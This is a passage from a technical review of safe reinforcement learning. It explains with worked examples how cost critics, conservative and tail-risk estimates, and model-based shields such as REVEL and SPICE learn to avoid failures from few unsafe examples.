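where the two counts are how often the pair appears in segments labelled safe and unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero. But a harmless posture that occurs in 200 safe runs and 300 unsafe ones gets an estimate of 0.4 and also counts as unsafe. If the labels are correct and cover every state and action, the only errors are therefore safe cases marked as unsafe. These errors can persist, as they can with a critic that blocks safe steps. The policy became too conservative when the researchers kept only the feedback from roughly the last two rounds of data collection, and they suspect that uncorrected errors of this kind were part of the reason.

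To save labels, the method shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states unlike those in earlier feedback. With one label per run, the simulated tasks took about 650 to 4,200 runs. At 30 seconds per run, labelling them would take a person about 5 to 35 hours.

Some tasks needed a label for every state instead of one for the whole run. In some environments the agent touches small obstacles only briefly, so one label for 1,000 steps gives little information about which of them was unsafe. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have counted as unsafe. The largest labelling job covered about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per label from the Pong experiment, that would be 73 days of continuous work. A script with access to the true cost function, rather than a person, supplied all the labels.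 Human labels would also contain mistakes, and the Road Runner experiment showed that these can matter a lot.

#### When the limit is unknown too

Chirra and colleagues assume that the limit on total cost is known. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops this assumption. Its learner receives one label for each run or partial run, and the label is "safe" if the hidden total cost stays within a hidden budget. In the experiments the budget was 25, so a run labelled safe could still contain up to 25 violations.

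Their model writes the probability that a run is safe as a product with one factor for each step:

$$P(\text{run is safe}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 1.$$

A factor of 1 means the step made no difference. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2 after a certain step, that step has a factor of 0.25 and gets most of the blame. Each factor depends on a compact summary of the run so far, because a violation that is harmless early on is decisive once the budget is nearly used up. The policy then learns to maximise reward while keeping the average sum of $\log p_t$ above $\log 0.9$.

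In the recorded examples, the inferred cost typically peaked just after the true total passed 25, with smaller peaks near other violations. This pattern suits a method that limits total cost. It would give a weaker signal to a critic that must block individual actions, because that critic must learn what led to the early violations as well as the one that took the total past 25.

Across 12 simulated tasks, Low and Kumar's method used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task. It needed fewer than the method of Chirra and colleagues in six of the eight tasks where they ran both. The final policies stayed within the budget on average in all 12 tasks, though in one case only just, with a cost of 24.7. A script again supplied the labels. The researchers first trained the model to about 95% accuracy on a public dataset of recorded runs, so other agents had already committed many of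 the violations it learned from, all of them in simulation.

A learner can start with far fewer labels if the designer supplies more knowledge. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with 10 safe and 10 unsafe traces and adds 50 labelled traces in each round, for a total of 520 after ten rounds. Twenty traces are enough to start because the designer writes the safety rule as a logical formula, and the learner uses the labels only to find the unknown numbers in it.

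#### Reusing another robot's labels

Labels from one robot can also be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function from the runs of a simple point robot, leaving out all information about the robot's body, and used it to train a four-legged robot without further feedback. In a task where the robot had to circle inside a boundary, the four-legged robot broke the limit on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained with the true cost function. It also earned about a quarter less reward, so the transferred cost function probably made it more cautious.

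This saves labels but not necessarily falls, because the four-legged robot still has to learn which of its own movements lead to harm.

### Failures before training or during it

If a critic doesn't get its failures beforehand, it has to collect them while the agent learns the task. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compare the two arrangements in a simulated town. Their agent chooses between options, which are fixed routines of many steps, such as driving to the next crossing on the left. The critic estimates the probability that a whole routine will finish safely:

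$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the probability that the current step is safe, and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that option $o$ ends in the next state. If the option ends there, only the current step counts. If it continues, $p(s,a)$ is multiplied by the probability that the remaining steps are safe, so two steps that are each safe with probability 0.9 give 0.81.

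This avoids two of the difficulties with ordinary cost critics. The recursion has a single solution without discounting, because every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The estimate also doesn't depend on the changing task policy, because the actions within an option follow a fixed routine. Recordings made under any policy can therefore train the critic, which removes the dilemma that Srinivasan and colleagues had with old data. The drawback is that somebody has to design the routines.

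Unsafe steps are easy to label here because a short logic program marks a step as unsafe if it would enter a cell with a pedestrian or one in a military zone, and the researchers assume that the sensors are perfect. In principle, such a rule could even supply unsafe examples without any violations. If $p(s,a)$ is zero, the training target is zero whatever comes next, so the agent wouldn't need to take the step. But in the experiments, the critic trained on steps that the agent did take.

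The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and then rescales, which makes dangerous options rare rather than blocking them at a fixed threshold. On the larger of two maps, the agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations while it learned the task. The agent whose critic learned online had 83% fewer violations than an agent that used the same options with an adjustable cost penalty. On the smaller map, where the agent had to repeat its last movement 30% of the time, the reductions were 99% with pre-training and 80% without.

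The smaller map also allows a comparison with a shield that applies the same rules but looks only one step ahead. The pre-trained critic cut violations by 98% relative to that shield, and the online critic by 75%. Looking further ahead helps when the agent can't always stop in time.

The percentages don't show how many violations remain. In the researchers' tuning runs, the method that penalises cost averaged 773 violations on the larger map and 77 on the smaller one. If it did about as well in the main experiment, the agent with the online critic had roughly 130 and 15. The total for the pre-trained critic is unknown because Ascari and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred during its pre-training. Their comparison is good evidence that pre-training moves failures out of the task itself, but it doesn't show that the critic needs fewer failures overall.

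These results are for a neural critic, a small network that trains repeatedly on stored transitions. The researchers also built a tabular version, with a separate entry for each position, option and time of day (pedestrians appear only during school hours). The table has 14,792 entries for the larger map and 4,232 for the smaller. When it learns online, each new observation replaces at least 99% of the old entry, so one failure is enough to mark the step that caused it. Both versions are practical only because the maps are so simple, which also makes the maps a weak test of how many failures a network would need on a real robot.

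### Harmful text

Examples of failure are much easier to collect for language models. A harmful answer does little damage if nobody acts on it, though it may harm the person who reads and labels it.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) was an early use of such labels in a constrained formulation. People judged how helpful and how harmful a model's answers were, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. The language model then learned to maximise reward subject to a limit on cost. The cost model scores complete answers, so it acts as a learned cost function, like the ones trained on labelled runs, rather than as a critic that predicts future cost.

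A paper from February 2026 instead prompts a language model to act as the critic. This critic scored between 97.6% and 98.0% on 100 hand-made test cases. With so few cases, two errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and hand-made cases may be clearer than those that come up in use.

This prompted critic also differs from the cost critics in robotics because it detects violations in text that is already written instead of forecasting long-run cost. Detection at that point is early enough if the text itself is the harm, since a controller can withhold the text before anyone sees it. If the harm builds up over many individually harmless steps, the prompted critic can replace the person who labels the failures, but something else still has to learn which steps lead to them.

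## Cautious estimates when failures are few

When a cost critic has few failures to learn from, many of its estimates will be wrong. An estimate that is too low lets the robot take a dangerous step, while one that is too high only stops it from taking a safe one. A designer can therefore train the critic to overstate the risk where data are scarce. Bharadhwaj and colleagues developed such a conservative critic for agents that start with no knowledge of danger and receive only a 0/1 failure signal. Anderson and colleagues use a variant of it as a baseline.

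### A loss that raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions

The critic learns by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] \;-\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;+\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the buffer of recorded transitions, $\pi$ is the current task policy, $y$ is the usual training target from the recursion, and $w$ is a positive weight. The squared error pulls each estimate towards its target, as in any cost critic. Because training minimises the total, the term with the minus sign pushes up the average estimate for the actions that $\pi$ would choose in the recorded states. The term with the plus sign pushes down the average estimate for the actions in the buffer.

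If the policy still acts as it did in the data, both terms cover the same actions and nearly cancel. A critic that stores a separate estimate for every state and action shows the effect exactly. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y + w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Take $w = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, and suppose that long steps make up 25% of the data. If the policy also proposes a long step 25% of the time, the estimate stays at its target. At 30% it rises by 0.1. If the data contain no long steps at all, no squared error holds the estimate back, and it rises until it reaches 1, where the method caps it.

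The estimated risk of long steps can also fall. It drops by 0.3 if the policy proposes them only 10% of the time. So the critic overstates only the average risk of the actions that the policy now prefers, not the risk of every action.

This partly solves the problem of the all-zero critic. Even if the robot has never fallen and every target is zero, the loss raises the estimates for unfamiliar proposals, so the critic may reject a leap down the stairs. But it is just as likely to reject a harmless sidestep that is equally unfamiliar, because the raised estimates depend on unfamiliarity and the data contain no evidence about danger. The loss also doesn't directly raise the estimate for an action that appears neither in the data nor among the policy's proposals.

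### A threshold that moves with the failure rate

Like the agent of Srinivasan and colleagues, this one redraws rejected actions and falls back on the least risky candidate if none passes. It draws up to 100 candidates, and its threshold $\epsilon$ changes after every round of data collection:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{observed failure rate}),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per run, and the observed rate comes from the previous round. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\chi = 0.03$ and a failure rate of 0.02, the threshold is 0.0001. With a failure rate of 0.10 it is −0.0007, which no estimated probability can satisfy, so the agent has to fall back on the least risky candidate.

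Even after a round without failures, the threshold is extremely strict. It is 0.0003, and a 5% chance of falling 500 steps from now scores 0.00033. An accurate critic would therefore reject most actions that carry any appreciable risk, and the fallback would choose the action at most steps. As Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the implementation, the agent picks the candidate with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest of all if none pass. Both rules pick the same action when the agent draws all 100 candidates, so the exact threshold may hardly matter.

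Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates makes the critic's errors more dangerous. Suppose all 100 candidates have a true risk of 0.10, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The agent will then pick the action whose risk the critic has underestimated most, with an estimate of around 0.025. This is a good reason to push estimates upwards, particularly for unfamiliar actions, where the errors are probably largest.

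### What the failure bound requires

The critic also influences training, because the policy pays an adjustable penalty for estimated risk. In addition, each update may change the policy only slightly. The measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, and the method keeps its average below a limit $\delta$. Under these conditions, the probability that the new policy fails during a run satisfies, with high probability,

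$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ comes from estimating the failure rate from a limited number of runs. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions. $A_{\max}$ is the largest average change in risk that one action from the new policy causes in any state.

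This bound is uninformative at the paper's settings. The only general limit the paper gives for $A_{\max}$ is 2, and using that limit with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes the last term about 2,800. $\Delta$ would have to be 28 to cancel that term, but the critic can't overstate an action's extra risk by more than 2, because every estimate lies between 0 and 1. The requirements also conflict, since small updates shrink the last term but keep the policy close to its recent data, where the conservative terms nearly cancel.

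The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold. The fallback breaks this assumption, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They need the fallback because an overly cautious critic might otherwise reject every action and stall the run.

A further theorem bounds the total number of failures over $T$ steps, which grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$ if the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the training iterations $t$. This resembles the bound of Xiong and colleagues, but the proof relies on the same large overstatement, and the bound is infinite for a robot with continuous states.

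### Fewer failures during training

The experiments are more encouraging. They covered five simulated environments, with four random seeds in each. In two, a point agent or a car had to cross a maze with traps and would die if it spent 25 steps in them. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, in one without toppling it and in the other without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand.

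The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Some other methods also reached almost zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic did so much sooner. The critic had no pre-training, so these counts, unlike the Recovery RL results, include the failures it learned from. They are therefore evidence that an agent can learn a task with fewer failures in total.

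It is less clear that the conservative loss caused the improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for this loss and found nearly the same performance. By the formula above, that range of weights should change the overstatement a hundredfold, at least until the estimates reach their cap. They don't report a run with a weight of zero, so redrawing actions and penalising the policy may account for much of the improvement.

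Quite a few failures remained even with $\chi = 0$. The researchers blame the critic's approximation error early in training and report that the failure rate generally dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A better network would not remove all of this error, because some of it comes from missing information.

In another test, the researchers added 1,000 hand-labelled transitions to the car's buffer before training, marking a transition as unsafe if the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved most. One step inside a trap isn't a failure, so these labels could teach the critic about danger without the car having to fail.

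A conservative critic therefore mainly reduces failures during learning. The experiments don't measure how many failures the critic needs before its estimates are accurate. The critic could even take longer to become accurate, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions learns nothing about them.

### Disagreement between critics

Training an ensemble of critics is another way to find out where data is lacking. The critics start from different random weights, so they tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. A controller can then use their average estimate plus one standard deviation as a cautious estimate. If five critics rate a familiar step between 0.09 and 0.11, with an average of 0.10, the cautious estimate is about 0.11. If they rate a new step at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.20, the average is also 0.10, but the cautious estimate is 0.17.

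Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share. Five networks trained on a thousand safe crossings will probably all give an estimate near zero for a leap, and their agreement will look like confidence. The conservative loss at least raises the estimate for a leap if the policy proposes one. This may partly explain why it led to fewer failures than an ensemble of 20 critics in the experiments of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

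An agent can also use disagreement to explore. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train three cost critics. While the agent collects data, they *subtract* one standard deviation from the predicted cost and add two standard deviations to the predicted reward. The agent shifts each action slightly towards higher reward and lower cost under these optimistic estimates, so it tends to try actions whose effects are uncertain. This can correct false alarms that a cautious agent would never test, but it probably leads to more violations during data collection.

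An ensemble supplies no failures, so the critic still needs them. The ensemble can only help an agent decide whether to avoid places where it lacks evidence or to collect evidence there.

### The worst tenth of outcomes

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of average cost can fail to reveal a serious risk. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the limit.

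Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, therefore limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Their critic predicts both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of future cost. If future cost follows a bell curve, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is

$$\mu + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma.$$

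$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability below it, and $\varphi$ is the height of the curve there. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is about 1.755. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes is about 24. If the standard deviation rises to 9, that average rises to 25.8, which exceeds a limit of 25 even though the mean hasn't changed.

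But the costs of rare failures don't follow a bell curve. The policy with ten bad runs has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula estimates an average cost of about 63 for the worst tenth of runs, when the true average is 100. In a 2023 follow-up, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that assuming a bell curve may underestimate the cost. They also tested a critic that predicts quantiles, the cost levels below which given fractions of outcomes fall, and found that it produced more cautious behaviour.

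Quantiles are hard to estimate in a rare tail because it contains little data. The worst hundredth of 100 runs, for example, is a single run. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that the error in the tail average is at most the typical error of the estimated quantiles divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. This bound is about 3 times the typical quantile error for the worst tenth of outcomes and 10 times for the worst hundredth.

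A tail critic is thus likely to need more bad outcomes than one that predicts the mean. It can make the policy's bad runs rarer or milder after training, but it has no such advantage over a mean critic when the signal is 0/1 and runs end at the first failure. If the robot falls in 5% of its runs, the undiscounted cost averages 0.5 over the worst tenth of them, which is the failure probability divided by 0.1. Limiting this average is the same as limiting the failure probability, as long as that probability is below 10%.

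#### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether trained policies kept their tail cost, the average cost of the worst tenth of their runs, within a budget of 25. Five standard algorithms that limit mean cost failed in all three navigation tasks tested, with tail costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm had a mean cost of 19, which was within its limit, but a tail cost of 139.

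Four kinds of stronger constraint, including critics that predict quantiles, didn't help in navigation. As the penalties rose, the agents stopped earning reward before the tail of the cost distribution came within budget. In the densest comparison, none of the 17 policies reached the safe region.

The four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit, were easier. The researchers' own method kept the tail within budget on every seed in three of them and on four seeds out of five in the fourth. Their version of Yang and colleagues' method succeeded on every seed in two tasks, but in one of these it stayed safe without doing the task, with an average return of −683 compared with 2,656 for their own method.

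The tail estimate may not have made the difference. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with the mean cost in two of the locomotion tasks, every policy still kept the tail of its costs within budget, and average return was higher in the one task where training time was equal. They suggest that controlling the tail depends on whether the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. In one button-pressing task, only 7% of runs were safe, so no weighting of the critic's estimates could have made that policy reliable.

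This explanation fits the results, but the tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and those without one were all navigation tasks, so other differences between the two groups could be responsible. The study also evaluates policies after training, and its quantile critics drew a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored transitions with the highest cost. It therefore gives no reason to think that a tail critic can be trained with fewer violations.

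### When caution goes too far

A conservative critic can fail by rating too many actions as dangerous. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) mapped the estimated cost around a simulated car that had to steer through 20 hazards. The ordinary critic understated where the hazards began, while the conservative one raised its estimates almost everywhere. The policy learns from the slope of the estimate, so such a flat map doesn't show which direction is safer. The mean squared error of the slopes was 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

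Their remedy is to apply caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. For each transition in a training batch, they calculate

$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the network's weights, $g_i$ is the same gradient for transition $i$ in the batch, and $\delta$ is now a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is low if many other transitions affect the weights in the same way. For a network with a single weight, $\delta = 0.1$ and gradients of 1, a transition with 99 others like it scores 0.01. A transition with no others like it scores 0.91.

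The conservative term then gets the weight $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. In this example, the common transition gets a weight of 0.01 and the unusual one gets 0.65, or 1.29 if it also looks costly. The method compares the recorded action with alternatives from the whole action space rather than from the current policy, so it also covers dangerous actions that the policy never proposes. (The printed loss would push the alternatives' estimates down, which is probably a sign error, because the text describes the cautious version.)

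Cautious estimates alone would not reduce the critic's uncertainty, so a refinement step takes the most uncertain transitions and assigns each one a cost by interpolating between its nearest neighbours whose costs are well known. If a neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 1, the new target is 0.25. An extra penalty stops the critic's estimates from changing too much.

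This part of the method could reduce the number of failures needed to train a critic, since one costly transition affects the estimates for several others. But it assumes that cost varies smoothly, which isn't true when, for example, there is a gap between two safe footholds. The formula also interpolates the cost of a single step, whereas the critic should estimate long-run cost, so the refinement might lower the estimate for a robot that is about to fall. The experiments use a graded cost signal and don't test how few failures would be enough.

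With the new critic, the error in the slopes fell to 0.10. The headline claim of about 40% fewer violations is less impressive than it sounds, because Bethell and colleagues illustrate it by comparison with an agent that has no safety mechanism. Compared with the conservative critic, average cost was 4% lower in the task with 20 hazards and 8% higher in the easier of two tasks where a car had to press the right button. The clearer improvement was in reward. Ten test runs after training show how the methods trade success against cost:

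| Method | Easier button task: success | Average cost | Harder button task: success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Ordinary critic | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The ordinary critic produced the most cautious policies, so conservative estimates can't be the only cause of over-caution. Both modified-critic policies that usually completed the tasks exceeded the cost limit of 5. The averages are also very uncertain because there were only ten runs (the average of 15.9 has a standard deviation of 28.4).

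### Repairing a critic with counterexamples

A designer can also look for a critic's mistakes and correct them one at a time, instead of making it cautious everywhere. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose this for an agent that has already behaved unsafely, so recordings of unsafe trajectories exist. They train an initial critic on both unsafe and safe recordings. Like the critic of Yu and colleagues, it estimates the worst value of a graded safety signal, but here a negative value means failure.

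A search algorithm then looks for counterexamples, starting states from which the current policy fails. The critic trains again with the constraint that its estimate must be negative for every counterexample found. Next, the policy trains to maximise reward while keeping the critic's estimate for all these states at zero or above. If the policy still fails from any of them, the critic's estimates are still wrong, and both train again. Once the known failures are gone, the search resumes.

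Suppose the walking robot falls whenever it starts on a wet tile, but the critic rates that start as safe. An ordinary loss would average this one error with thousands of correct estimates. Here, the critic must rate that start as unsafe before the policy can change. After the update, the robot might no longer fall that way but slip in a new way, and the next round would add that failure.

If the critic forgets earlier failures, the policy may return to its original behaviour and the procedure can loop forever. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data, but even then they can't guarantee that the procedure will end. If it ends, and the search algorithm always finds a counterexample when one exists, the final policy is safe from every starting state. This guarantee comes from the search algorithm, so it holds even if the critic is still wrong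 elsewhere.

The method can search directly for rare failures that random practice might take thousands of episodes to reach, and the critic can retain a failure without the robot repeating it. Each counterexample is still an unsafe trajectory, however. Boetius and Leue assume deterministic dynamics and a simulator in which such runs do no harm, so the method would reduce real-world accidents rather than the need for unsafe trajectories. They had not yet tested the algorithm, and their proposal doesn't establish how many counterexamples a real robot would need.

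## Checking actions against a one-step model

If a designer can write down the unsafe states, the agent only has to learn how its actions change its state. A controller can then calculate whether a proposed action would lead to an unsafe state. Anderson and two colleagues use this approach in SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration). They and Abhinav Verma had earlier built a system that did such calculations with a hand-written model.

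### A worst-case model written by hand

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) named the earlier system REVEL in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. For each task, they wrote a worst-case model that takes a state and an action and returns a set containing every possible next state. They based these models on the task's physics and replaced curved functions, such as the sine, with straight-line upper and lower bounds.

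REVEL combines a neural task policy with a simpler backup policy made of linear pieces. A verification program looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the backup policy never leaves, even in the worst case. If every possible result of the network's action lies in this set, REVEL uses that action; otherwise it uses the backup policy's. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover the network. This matters because the best tools of the time failed to verify any network from these tasks within half an hour.

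The user has to supply the first backup policy. REVEL then improves it five times during training by making it imitate the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe. These updates are slow, taking 87% of the computing time on average in eight of the ten tasks.

The results give no violation count for REVEL, because its proof rules out violations for a fixed number of steps, provided that the handwritten model covers everything that can happen. The researchers counted how often two algorithms without such a proof broke the safety rule during training, averaged over five runs. One was DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, with a penalty for violations in its reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits average cost.

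| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 |
| Road with a speed limit | 0 | 0 |
| The same in two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Road with noise | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Road with noise in two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the path | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle in the path | 96 | 118.6 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Following another car | 4 | 673 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

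The pendulum run lasted about 100,000 steps, so CPO broke the rule roughly once every ten steps. It did so even though the researchers had lowered its tolerance for violations from 25 to 1.

REVEL needs no unsafe trajectories because the designer supplies the unsafe states and the dynamics. For many robots, nobody can write a worst-case model that is both correct and narrow enough to be useful. Anderson, Verma and colleagues name the fixed model as a limitation, and SPICE instead learns the model from data.

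### How SPICE checks an action

In each round, the agent runs 10 real episodes, and the algorithm fits a one-step model to all the transitions recorded so far. The task policy then trains on 70 episodes simulated with this model. From the second round on, a shield checks every action before the agent executes it in the real environment.

The shield starts by approximating the model near the current state and the proposed action with a linear formula:

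$$x' = Ax + Bu + c + \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $x'$ is the next state. The matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $c$ come from the model's value and slopes at that point. Each component of the unknown error $\Delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The following step would be intractable for a complex model, such as a deep network, without this simplification.

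That step uses weakest preconditions, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in 1976 as a way to reason about programs. If a program returns $x + 1$ and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is $x > -1$. Requiring $x > 5$ would also guarantee a positive result but would exclude harmless inputs. In SPICE, the "program" is the linear model, and the condition on its output is that the next few states are safe.

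Anderson and colleagues give the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Its speed changes according to $v' = v + 0.1a + e$, where $a$ is the acceleration and the random error $e$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9. The shield checks the next two steps, so it requires $v_1 \le 1$ and $v_2 \le 1$.

The shield works backwards from the last state. It replaces $v_2$ with its worst-case value, which turns $v_2 \le 1$ into $v_1 + 0.1a_1 + 0.01 \le 1$. Replacing $v_1$ in the same way leaves two conditions that mention only the current speed and the two accelerations:

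$$0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.01 \le 1, \qquad 0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 + 0.02 \le 1$$

They simplify to $a_0 \le 0.9$ and $a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8$.

Now suppose the task policy proposes $a_0 = 1$, which breaks the first condition. The shield looks for the permitted plan whose first action is closest to the proposal. In general it solves

$$\min \; \lVert u_0 - u_0^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the linear conditions on } u_0, \dots, u_{H-1},$$

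where $u_0^*$ is the proposed action and $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. A problem with a squared distance and linear conditions is a quadratic program, and standard software solves these quickly. The later actions don't count towards the distance. They only have to exist, because the shield repeats the whole calculation at the next step.

The paper's answer of 0.8 for the car holds only if $a_1$ can't be negative. If the car can brake, the shield can allow $a_0 = 0.9$ and plan $a_1 = -0.1$, which keeps the worst-case speed at exactly 1 after both steps. The check therefore depends on the best the agent could do next, whereas an ordinary cost critic bases its estimate on what its policy will do.

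Looking several steps ahead matters most when actions take effect slowly. Suppose a robot's position must stay at or below 1. At each step, its position changes by 0.1 times its speed, and its speed by 0.1 times its acceleration. The robot is at 0.9, moving towards the limit at speed 0.8. Its next position will be 0.98 whatever its current acceleration $a$, so any acceleration passes a one-step check. Its position after two steps will be $1.06 + 0.01a$, so only braking with $a \le -6$ passes a two-step check. Earlier methods that combined a learned model with a linear cost looked only one step ahead and, as Anderson and colleagues point out, had to assume that the cost signal has little inertia.

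### Learning from uneventful transitions

The model only has to predict one step at a time, however many steps ahead the shield checks. Every recorded transition, safe or unsafe, helps it learn to do this by showing how an action changed the state.

The car's model has three unknown numbers: how much of the old speed remains, how much each unit of acceleration adds, and a constant. Without noise, three transitions are enough to find them:

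| Speed | Acceleration | Next speed | 0/1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The only solution is $v' = v + 0.1a$. The shield can use this equation to calculate that accelerating by 1 at a speed of 0.95 would take the car to 1.05, even though the car has never gone faster than 0.4. A critic trained on the last column learns nothing about danger. With noise, fitting the model takes more transitions, but they can all be safe.

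A one-step model reduces the need for unsafe data because it predicts only the next state, and the designer describes what is unsafe. A neural network could also learn $v' = v + 0.1a$ from safe driving.

The calculation relies on extrapolation, like the graded signal for the robot approaching the shelf. If the tyres start to slip above a speed of 0.9, no amount of data from slower driving will show it.

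Rare random events are also hard to model. Suppose a certain tile makes a robot slip in 2% of steps. After 30 steps on the tile, there is a 55% chance that the robot has never slipped, in which case a model based on observed frequencies would estimate the slip probability as zero. This is the same problem as with the all-zero critic, but the error is in the dynamics model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields based on such point estimates violated safety. Its own shield uses a range of probabilities consistent with the data. In the tile example, 30 steps without a slip still give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the slip probability, so a shield that uses the whole range would not treat the tile as harmless.

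### What SPICE needs in exchange

The designer has to describe the safe region as a union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat boundaries. This is easy for a speed limit, a rectangular obstacle or a maximum tilt of the torso. It is impossible if the state is a camera image, as in one of the Recovery RL mazes, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a collision. A critic can still be trained on these images, since it needs only the 0/1 signal that marks whether a collision happened.

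Regions with several parts also make the calculation harder. The space around a rectangular obstacle consists of four overlapping parts (left, right, above and below), so there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ ways to assign a part to each of five steps. SPICE instead requires the robot to stay in one part for all five steps, which leaves four quadratic programs. This rules out some safe paths around corners, but the loss is usually small because the robot can switch parts where they overlap.

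The horizon must be short because the model's errors accumulate with every step, and in several tasks very long horizons increased the number of violations. But with a horizon of one, the agent easily reached states with no safe action. Anderson and colleagues use five steps, so the shield can miss a danger that becomes unavoidable more than five steps before it occurs.

In the car example, each step adds 0.01 to the worst-case speed. Over 11 steps, a car that starts at 0.9 and can't brake could reach 1.01 without accelerating, so no plan passes the check. But if the errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, the car has less than a one in 80 billion chance of breaking the limit by coasting. When no plan passes, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which can't always keep the agent safe.

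The linear formula must also fit well everywhere the agent could reach within the horizon. For a smooth model, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the current state. Anderson and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of SPICE. It would probably be severe for a walking robot, whose movements change abruptly whenever a foot touches the floor.

The first round has no shield because there is no model yet. The agent acts at random for 10 episodes, and a walking robot would probably fall in most of them. SPICE doesn't need these falls the way a 0/1 critic does, so a cautious handwritten policy could collect the first data instead, as long as its actions were varied enough to reveal the dynamics. Anderson and colleagues instead suggest starting with a deliberately conservative model and refining it over time.

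### The guarantee and the model error it allows

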